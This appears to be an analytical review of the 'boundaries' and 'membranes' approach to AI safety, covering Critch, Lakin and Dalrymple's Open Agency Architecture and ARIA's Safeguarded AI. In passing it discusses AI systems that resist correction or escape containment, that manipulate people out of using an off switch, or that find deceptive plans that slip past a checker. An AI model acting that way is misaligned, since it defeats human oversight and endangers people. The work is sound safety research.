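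Two commenters thought profit was a better explanation. One said that a lab that took the risks seriously would have to fire the teams making its models more capable, which would destroy its business. The other agreed, and added that calling this an unwillingness to cross boundaries is possible but explains nothing new. You could test the two explanations by checking whether charities and public agencies, which have no profits to protect, are just as reluctant to take responsibility for the whole world. Critch doesn't make this comparison, and profit is the simpler explanation.

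The case for pivotal acts also depends on how quickly AI advances. As a commenter pointed out, small improvements in safety might add up in time if the transition is slow, but may not if AI becomes vastly more capable very suddenly. Thinking about boundaries helps us see the downsides of a pivotal act, but not whether there is time for anything else. One reader predicted that the sequence wouldn't address the main disagreements about pivotal acts, and Critch replied that "by default it's correct".

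Critch's one concrete proposal is to replace "tractability" with "approachability" in the three criteria that effective altruists use to choose problems (importance, neglectedness and tractability). The change would remind people that social systems have boundaries and aren't illnesses to be treated. Suppose one well-placed employee could force a new safety policy on a reluctant company. The problem looks tractable, but this approach may leave nobody at the company willing to keep the policy going.

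### Why Lakin prefers membranes

Lakin thought that several of the examples in Part 2 weren't boundaries in Critch's sense, and asked where the membrane was in work/life balance. Critch's definition makes this hard to answer, since a boundary has to separate a living system from its environment, and a person's job and private life belong to the same living system. Lakin accepted that people need such limits but thought they were more like preferences. He also doubted the Part 1 example of two social groups that have kept apart, because they may simply never have talked, with nothing actively maintaining the separation.

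In *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023), Lakin and a co-author proposed the stricter criterion that a membrane has to maintain itself. A bacterium's membrane and territory that an army defends both meet this criterion, but a line on a map doesn't. If someone says you crossed their boundaries by yelling at them, you broke a rule they set about how to treat them, which isn't the same as breaching a membrane.

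A commenter replied that some people do defend their social boundaries, for instance by threatening to shoot anyone who repeats an insult. Lakin answered that if a threat were enough to create a boundary, he could draw his own around someone else and shoot anyone who tried to talk to that person. Critch defended the word "boundaries" because he thought LessWrong readers underestimated how often social norms concern real barriers to information. He wanted people to stop treating norms and boundaries as the same thing, and to see that norms are often about when and how to cross a boundary.

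Lakin's criterion suits a technical definition better, because it keeps people from creating a boundary merely by announcing one. But it leaves out much of what Part 2 covers, including most of the ways colleagues and activists overstep. It also doesn't satisfy a critic in another thread, who argued that boundaries are a poor target for AI safety because anyone with enough power can move them.

### Corrigibility and changing preferences

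In Part 3b, Critch applies boundaries to AI alignment problems that readers had voted on. He wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, so he avoids saying that humans "prefer" to have a boundary respected.

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Critch divides this into two conditions. The AI must open its own boundary so that people can shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also respect the boundary around people's ability to decide whether to correct it, so it mustn't manipulate what they perceive or think. The second condition, which Garrabrant suggested, is useful because an AI with a working off switch could still talk everyone out of using it.

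This only restates the problem in new terms. Critch says a solution would prescribe how and when the AI should open its boundary, but he doesn't provide one. A solution would also have to specify to whom the AI should open up, since an AI that opened its boundary to anyone would let a thief rewrite it. The condition on manipulation also has the same problem with deception as Critch's definition.

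The related problem of preference plasticity is how to define alignment when human preferences change. Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence, but we have no comparable rule for preferences. If we did, we could ask AI systems to follow it when they influence us. Critch thinks people's preferences tend to drift towards those of the people around them, and that this helps them cooperate.

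Critch hopes to learn from embryos, whose cells build a body by opening and closing channels to their neighbours. The biologist Michael Levin has studied how these channels, called gap junctions, let cells make decisions as a group and affect how cancer forms. Critch thinks the principles behind gap junctions might show when people should let others change their minds. This research direction partly answers the worry about loneliness, because it makes opening a boundary as important as keeping it closed.

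Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that people influence each other's beliefs mainly through which topics and considerations they pay attention to. Critch thought this was probably right. If it is, an AI could change what people believe just by choosing which true things to show them, and a rule against telling them falsehoods wouldn't prevent this.

### Learned optimisers and containment

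Training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that pursues its own goals. Critch describes three nested loops: running the model, training it, and the human effort to specify what the training should reward. Things go wrong when an inner loop breaks the abstractions that an outer loop relies on.

An abstraction here is a simplified description of the world that you can use to make predictions. Critch writes Abstr for the map from the full state of the world, w, to its simplified description. T is the world's true transition function, and T′ is the rule for predicting the next simplified description. The abstraction is accurate if

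T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w))

An abstraction works if simplifying first and then predicting gives about the same result as letting the world run and then simplifying. Suppose a shopkeeper tracks only how many tins are on the shelf. Selling three lowers the count by three, whichever tins they are, so the abstraction works. If an AI rewarded for a high count fills the shelf with empty tins, customers start bringing them back, and the shopkeeper can no longer use the count to predict what happens next.

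This comes closer to a method, because we could measure how far the two sides of the formula differ. But we would first have to know which abstractions people use, and Critch doesn't say how to train a system to preserve them. An AI also shouldn't preserve all of them. For example, mobile phones broke the assumption that dialling a number reaches a particular house, and few people would call that a violation.

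Containment means confining an AI to a box with a few restricted output channels. Critch advises defining the box by information flow rather than by preferences. He would specify what may cross the boundary, which engineers can check without knowing what anybody wants. Some people have instead argued that an aligned AI would stay in its box simply because we want it to. Critch's principle is usable for designing a box, but it doesn't tell us which messages are safe to let out.

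A commenter disputed Critch's reason for the advice, which was that boundaries are more objective than preferences. The commenter argued that preferences also exist in the world, and some may be completely visible, as when you can read a program's source code. But the commenter conceded that human preferences usually aren't visible. Preferences you can't see are probably inside a boundary, and the boundary will be easier to detect. Critch's practical point therefore still holds without the claim that boundaries are a more objective kind of thing. Preferences still matter, because whether a crossing is welcome depends on what the person inside wants, though asking for consent is often easier than working out all their preferences.

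### The electrician

Consequentialism means choosing actions for their consequences alone. For many goals, an AI that reasons this way may have reason to resist correction or escape confinement. Critch's alternative is *scoped consequentialism*, in which an agent has a goal and a scope, and pursues the goal using only reasoning and actions within the scope.

His example is an electrician repairing your home. By default, the outside world is supposed to affect your home only through your decisions, so you are the boundary between your home and the electrician. When you agree to the repairs, you open that boundary for one purpose. The repairs then become a boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. The electrician may affect the rest of your life only through the work you agreed to.

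If an electrician sneaked in to unplug your living-room heater, that would be a violation even if it prevented an electrical fault. But if the electrician overhears you discussing *Game of Thrones* with your mother on the phone and makes a joke, nobody should complain to the company, and Critch takes this as a reason to make boundaries approximate. It would be a violation for the electrician to hack your broken thermostat so that it emails your mother from your account, because thermostats aren't supposed to send emails and electricians aren't supposed to use your account. This is true even though the electrician has directly touched only electrical things and the email might ask her to bring wire cutters.

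Critch thinks it would be a mistake to combine the goal and the scope in a single objective function. He says he hopes to explain why but never gives a general argument. A simple example supports his view. If the agent loses 20 points for leaving the scope, it will read your email whenever it expects to gain more than 20 points by doing so. Raising the penalty makes this rarer, but the agent still has a reason to look for cases where the gain exceeds the penalty, whereas an agent that reasons only within its scope wouldn't look for them.

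Limiting what an agent thinks about can also be dangerous. Before cutting the power, a good electrician checks whether anyone upstairs depends on a ventilator. The agent therefore has to consider some things outside the job to avoid harming them, but not to exploit them. Scoped consequentialism is still a design goal rather than a method, because Critch doesn't explain how to draw the line between the two or train a system to respect it.

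It also isn't clear that scopes are natural boundaries, which Critch assumes only conditionally. The electrician's scope comes from an agreement, and an agreement isn't a membrane by Lakin's criterion. One commenter tried to connect the two by assuming that everyone minds their own business by default and has further duties only where they have agreed to them. On this view, a farmer who fails to save a stranger from a heart attack does no harm, but a doctor who neglects a patient does. The commenter said that people agree to laws requiring them to rescue strangers by living in the society. That weakens the idea of agreement considerably, since most people never had a choice.

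### Doing enough, and deciding with a twin

Critch also treats mild optimisation (getting an AI to stop when it has done enough) together with impact regularisation (penalising it for side effects). He suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep a living or life-supporting system working, such as enough food for a person or enough repairs to stop a road damaging cars. "Too much" often means violating a boundary, for example by invading someone's privacy or destroying a park to build a road. These criteria are plausible, but Critch doesn't turn them into a stopping rule or a penalty. People also usually want more than they need to keep going, so "enough" still depends partly on their preferences.

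The last problem is how to define what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Critch's definition of a living system already identifies the active boundary, A, as the part to change. The difficulty arises in cases like the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If you change one twin's action and hold the other's fixed, defecting is always better by 1. But the twins will make the same choice, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each, and they should cooperate.

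Critch argues that no Markov blanket makes one twin independent of the other, so we should treat them as a single organism for this decision. This agrees with functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. But his explanation gives the right answer only to someone who already knows that the twins will choose alike, so it restates the solution without providing a way to find it. Critch had acknowledged in Part 3a that functional decision theory only moves the question of where to draw boundaries from physical space to the space of possible algorithms.

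## Membranes as a safety specification for AI

Scoped consequentialism works only if the agent keeps to its scope. In December 2022, Dalrymple proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a design in which nobody has to trust the agent to stay within it. A powerful AI proposes plans, a separate program checks each plan against a model of the world, and people reject any plan that would violate human boundaries.

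### Checking plans against a model of the world

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) proposes a design in which AI systems and human experts first write a mathematical model of the parts of the world relevant to the task. People must be able to understand this model as well as they understand existing science. Other AI systems help people state, in the language of the model, which outcomes they want and which they want to rule out. A training process then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a model checker tries to prove that the policy stays within these limits. The checker may use AI to find a proof faster, but a mistake by that AI can't make the checker accept a false proof. Finally, human representatives compare what would happen with and without the policy and decide whether to deploy it.

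For caution, the world model contains a set of probability distributions, and a plan has to pass under every one of them. Suppose people will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a plan violates someone's boundary. If the chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 500 across the distributions, the plan fails, because the experts couldn't rule out the distribution in which it is 1 in 500.

Boundaries come into the plan through what Dalrymple calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis concerns features of finite trajectories, which are scores for possible courses of events over a limited time, with 0 as the best score. Dalrymple conjectures that there is a set of features that meets three conditions:

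1. People can understand the features.
2. If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
3. It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the features to 0 using technology within the reach of science.

The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. A rule that nothing may enter anyone's body would prevent many catastrophes, but it would also forbid breathing. Dalrymple was optimistic that a workable set of features exists, largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's progress in formalising boundaries. According to an explanation of the plan that Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, most of these features would be violations of Markov blankets.

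Dalrymple meant all this as a stopgap. He wanted an AI that could end the "acute risk period", in which someone might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe, and he thought this didn't require teaching it much about human values. In a comment from January 2023, he said his favourite target was defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which he considered much less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values". He also thought it less "buck-passing" than corrigibility, presumably because a corrigible AI lets whoever corrects it decide what it should do.

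Dalrymple also hoped that a rule about boundaries would still make sense if an AI described the world in concepts very different from ours. This is harder to count on, because different choices of variables can give different boundaries. But under Dalrymple's main plan, humans would help write the world model and could label the people in it directly. The checker then wouldn't have to find them, unlike in Eisenstat's example, where the blanket had to identify the grasshopper.

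A commenter who summarised the plan pointed out that finding a policy that passes the check may be about as hard as building and aligning a very capable AI, and that the search for such a policy will tend to exploit any weakness in the specification. The second problem matters a lot for boundaries because Critch's measure of infiltration can miss deception. If the checker used only that measure, some plans that deceive people would pass, and a powerful search for effective plans might find them.

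### What Dalrymple, Garrabrant and Critch want

Before a workshop in February 2024, Lakin asked Dalrymple what he wanted from the idea. In the resulting dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple, 2024), Lakin put four claims to him:

1. The boundaries in question are those around beings that matter morally, mainly humans, and to some degree animals, plants and perhaps institutions and nations.
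2. Locating the important boundaries and protecting them would achieve much of what people mean by "safety" in AI safety, though not all of it.
3. This might actually be possible, for instance by using Markov blankets to locate the boundaries.
4. Protecting boundaries won't be enough, so people will also have to specify things like clean air and clean water, along with a manageably small set of other requirements.

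Dalrymple agreed with all four claims, and added to the first that boundaries might also be useful for modelling the world in general, as when engineers simulate a fluid by dividing it into cells and tracking the flow between them. The fourth claim is an important concession because it means that boundaries supply only part of the list that the deontic sufficiency hypothesis needs. Nobody has shown that the rest of the list is short.

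Dalrymple ultimately wants to formalise rules against three kinds of wrong, taken from the philosopher Garrett Cullity: harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. For the third, he suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. Lakin, who had been thinking along similar lines, noted that if you could scan and simulate someone's brain, they would no longer be sovereign from your perspective and the boundary would "fall apart". If he is right, people lose their boundaries, from an AI's perspective, just when it becomes most able to manipulate them. Dalrymple's suggestion would still protect people in that case, but only because it stipulates that they are players.

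Garrabrant is less concerned with protecting people. As Lakin understood him, he is interested in boundaries anywhere in the world that keep causes local and events predictable. He also wants to define them without presupposing time. Dalrymple agreed that the existing definition, in which the whole world moves forward in steps of a single clock, is "clearly inadequate". He would replace the clock with a partial order that records only which events can influence which others. This would help with the problem of how long a time step should last, since light always reaches the eye before it affects the brain. Dalrymple thought Garrabrant's more radical approach might be necessary but would make boundaries even harder to define.

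Critch wants to find the right procedure for crossing boundaries, so that any agent that follows it can cooperate safely with others. Dalrymple calls such a procedure a boundary protocol. He said that Critch's full vision would be "strictly superior" to his own if it worked, and explained why with the example of surgery. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumour, but an AI that protected boundaries without understanding protocols would stop the operation, and neither patient nor surgeon could prevent this.

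Dalrymple couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics of protocols, and hoped Critch would provide some pointers at the workshop. This is difficult because, at the moment the blade enters the skin, any measure of what crosses the boundary may give the same result for an operation and a stabbing. The difference lies in an earlier conversation, so the checker has to consider the whole course of events. Dalrymple's features make this possible because they are features of trajectories, but someone still has to define which conversations count as consent. The patient must have understood what she agreed to, nobody must have deceived her, and she must be able to change her mind before the operation. Critch's decision-rule condition doesn't supply this definition, because it doesn't distinguish a surgeon who lies to the patient from one who is honest.

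### Is protecting boundaries enough?

Dalrymple said people probably couldn't use the architecture to prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the Markov blanket and stopping it would mean crossing the boundary. It could still prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is about existential safety, so this limit doesn't count against it. With a protocol for consent, patients could also ask for treatment. But infections that people have already caught are inside the blanket too, so an AI that arrived during a pandemic could block further transmission but couldn't treat an unconscious patient without a rule for presumed consent.

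A commenter on Lakin's compilation described a case that does threaten existential safety. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, then stops maintaining the machines and lets everyone die. It respects everyone's boundaries throughout, in the sense that it never forces anything across them. The commenter concluded that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure existential safety.

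Lakin replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be theft. When Alice makes Bob a promise, he plans his future around it, so she has in effect given him a piece of herself, and she steals it if she breaks her word. This works for an AI that made a promise, but people could come to depend on an AI that never made one. It also fits badly with Lakin's criterion that a membrane has to maintain itself, since promises don't maintain themselves. Dalrymple's original proposal has a better answer, which is that the specification should guarantee a minimum of good things as well as limit bad ones. For instance, it would guarantee everyone access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. That would rule out the plan, but it does so by adding a welfare requirement, which supports the commenter's view that boundaries alone aren't enough.

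The commenter's other case was killing Hitler in 1940, for which Lakin considered a rule to minimise violations overall. This rule would permit the killing, but it would also permit killing an innocent person whenever that prevented two other killings. Most people who want firm boundaries want them to forbid this. Dalrymple's hypothesis partly avoids the choice by assuming that all the features can reach 0 together. If an AI is powerful enough to disable a tyrant's weapons without hurting anyone, it never has to trade one violation for another. A weaker AI would have to, so Lakin's question remains open for that case. A simple ban on violations would make the AI leave the tyrant alone, which could be terrible but might still be acceptable in a specification meant only to prevent extinction.

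A commenter on the dialogue asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries are based on keeping a person alive. A protocol based on consent would allow euthanasia, just as it allows surgery. But Critch defines a living system partly by a decision process that keeps itself going, and a patient who chooses to die, unlike one who chooses surgery, is ending that process. A rule to protect whatever keeps the system going would therefore forbid euthanasia. Lakin had said that consent doesn't always cancel a violation, but he didn't say when it does.

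The same commenter asked how much of a toxin you can give someone before you violate their boundary, and whether the carbon dioxide in your breath counts. It enters other people's bodies all the time without their permission, and it is harmless in a normal room but deadly at high enough concentrations. The threshold can't be derived from information flow, so it has to come from medicine. Lakin and Dalrymple wanted to specify clean air separately, and that specification would cover this case. Evan Miyazono, who helped to organise the workshops, later suggested calling limits of this kind "margins" or "viability regimes" to distinguish them from the physical edges of a body.

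The commenter proposed accepting that some boundaries are matters of choice and building systems around those the law already protects. This would make the architecture easier to deploy, and legislators have already settled many of the awkward thresholds. But existing law includes unjust borders, and the specification would then depend on a particular society's decisions, which is part of what Dalrymple hoped to avoid by using boundaries instead of human values.

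### Two workshops and a grant

The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop took place on 10–12 February 2024. Lakin lists thirteen participants, including Critch, Dalrymple, Garrabrant, Demski and Jeff Beck, who later co-wrote the paper on detecting moving blankets. The blogger Scott Alexander gave Lakin $40,000 for boundaries projects, which helped pay for a second event, the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop, in April. Lakin passed on about $10,000 of the remaining money to three researchers, including Thomas Cederborg, who was working on definitions of autonomy and boundaries.

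The organisers wanted the April workshop to make the mathematical choices that the first workshop had left open. Few people attended both, and Dalrymple couldn't come to the second. After Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, the participants agreed to spend the remaining time on related ideas. One group went through Virgo's talk on the good regulator theorem, which says roughly that anything that controls a system well must in some sense model it, and tried to define each term precisely. That session led to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), which recommends double categorical systems theory, a mathematical language for describing how systems fit together, as a natural way to talk about boundaries. Other participants wrote about nondeterminism and about generalising the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs enough different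 responses to match the disturbances it faces.

These write-ups are about which language to use, and they don't include a definition of a boundary violation that Dalrymple's checker could apply, or the mathematics of protocols he had hoped for. Miyazono proposed a more concrete problem for future work. Suppose scientists describe the same situation with two models, such as one of cells and one of whole organisms. If something counts as a boundary violation in the first, we should be able to identify the same violation in the second. Solving this would help with Dalrymple's worry about AI systems that use unfamiliar concepts. But Miyazono warned that pursuing it could lead well away from Critch's four-part division of the world.

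### Safeguarded AI without boundaries

By then, Dalrymple had a much larger project. He had become a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, and in March 2024 he added a note to his 2022 post saying that his thesis for ARIA had made it largely outdated. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, kept the idea of a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system against a world model before anyone deploys it. He didn't mention Critch's boundaries. His example of a safety specification, in simplified notation, is

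P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and wouldn't be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The checker runs the world model twice under the same unknown conditions, once with the AI and once without it, and counts only the harm the AI adds. Dalrymple left the definition of "harmed" to the people using the system, who could still define it as a boundary violation. He doesn't explain why boundaries disappeared. One likely reason is that he planned to demonstrate the method on problems such as balancing electricity grids, where engineers already know what counts as a failure.

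This formula handles the AI that runs the economy better than a ban on crossing boundaries does, but only with the right baseline. If "doing nothing" means that the AI never took over, people would have kept running their own farms, so their starvation counts as harm. If someone repeats the check years later, when only the AI can run the farms, everyone starves if the AI does nothing, so a plan to abandon them counts as adding no harm and passes.

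In the broader paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also specify safety in terms of harm, using the example of an AI that never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once because any single one may be inadequate.

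ARIA's programme has since moved further from the original plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA no longer needed to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. He wanted to build general tools for mathematical proof and demonstrate them on a formally verified firewall. He chose a firewall to protect power grids and water systems from hackers, and did not draw on Critch's theory, although a firewall was one of Critch's original examples of a boundary.

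Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple is its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), focuses on verifying software, starting with cybersecurity. It still gives the comparison with doing nothing as an example of a specification, but doesn't mention boundaries either. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The best-funded project to grow out of the Open Agency Architecture therefore no longer tests whether boundaries can serve as a safety specification.

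In the experiments on detecting boundaries, none of the researchers had an AI propose plans and then rejected the ones that violated someone's boundary. Critch's 2026 essay on Schelling goodness continues the moral side of the idea in its argument about stealing, but it doesn't give a specification that a checker could use.

Lakin was still drawing attention to the idea in July 2025, when he commented on Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) and linked it to his dialogue with Dalrymple and to the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Neyman proposes that the leading powers jointly build a superintelligent AI whose main job is to keep the peace. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and prevent anyone from building a rival that could overpower it. Neyman developed the proposal independently and later learned that Dalrymple and the researcher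 Eric Drexler had considered something very similar in 2022.

The connection is closer than his short comment suggests, because the night watchman would enforce the fallback that Critch wanted boundaries to provide in bargaining. It would also prevent extortion in negotiations between states. One commenter pointed out that banning war would change every country's best alternative to an agreement. The commenter thought existing property rights without war might be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but saw no equivalent for unclaimed resources in space. Disputed borders are just as difficult, and Neyman accepts that the powers might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign.
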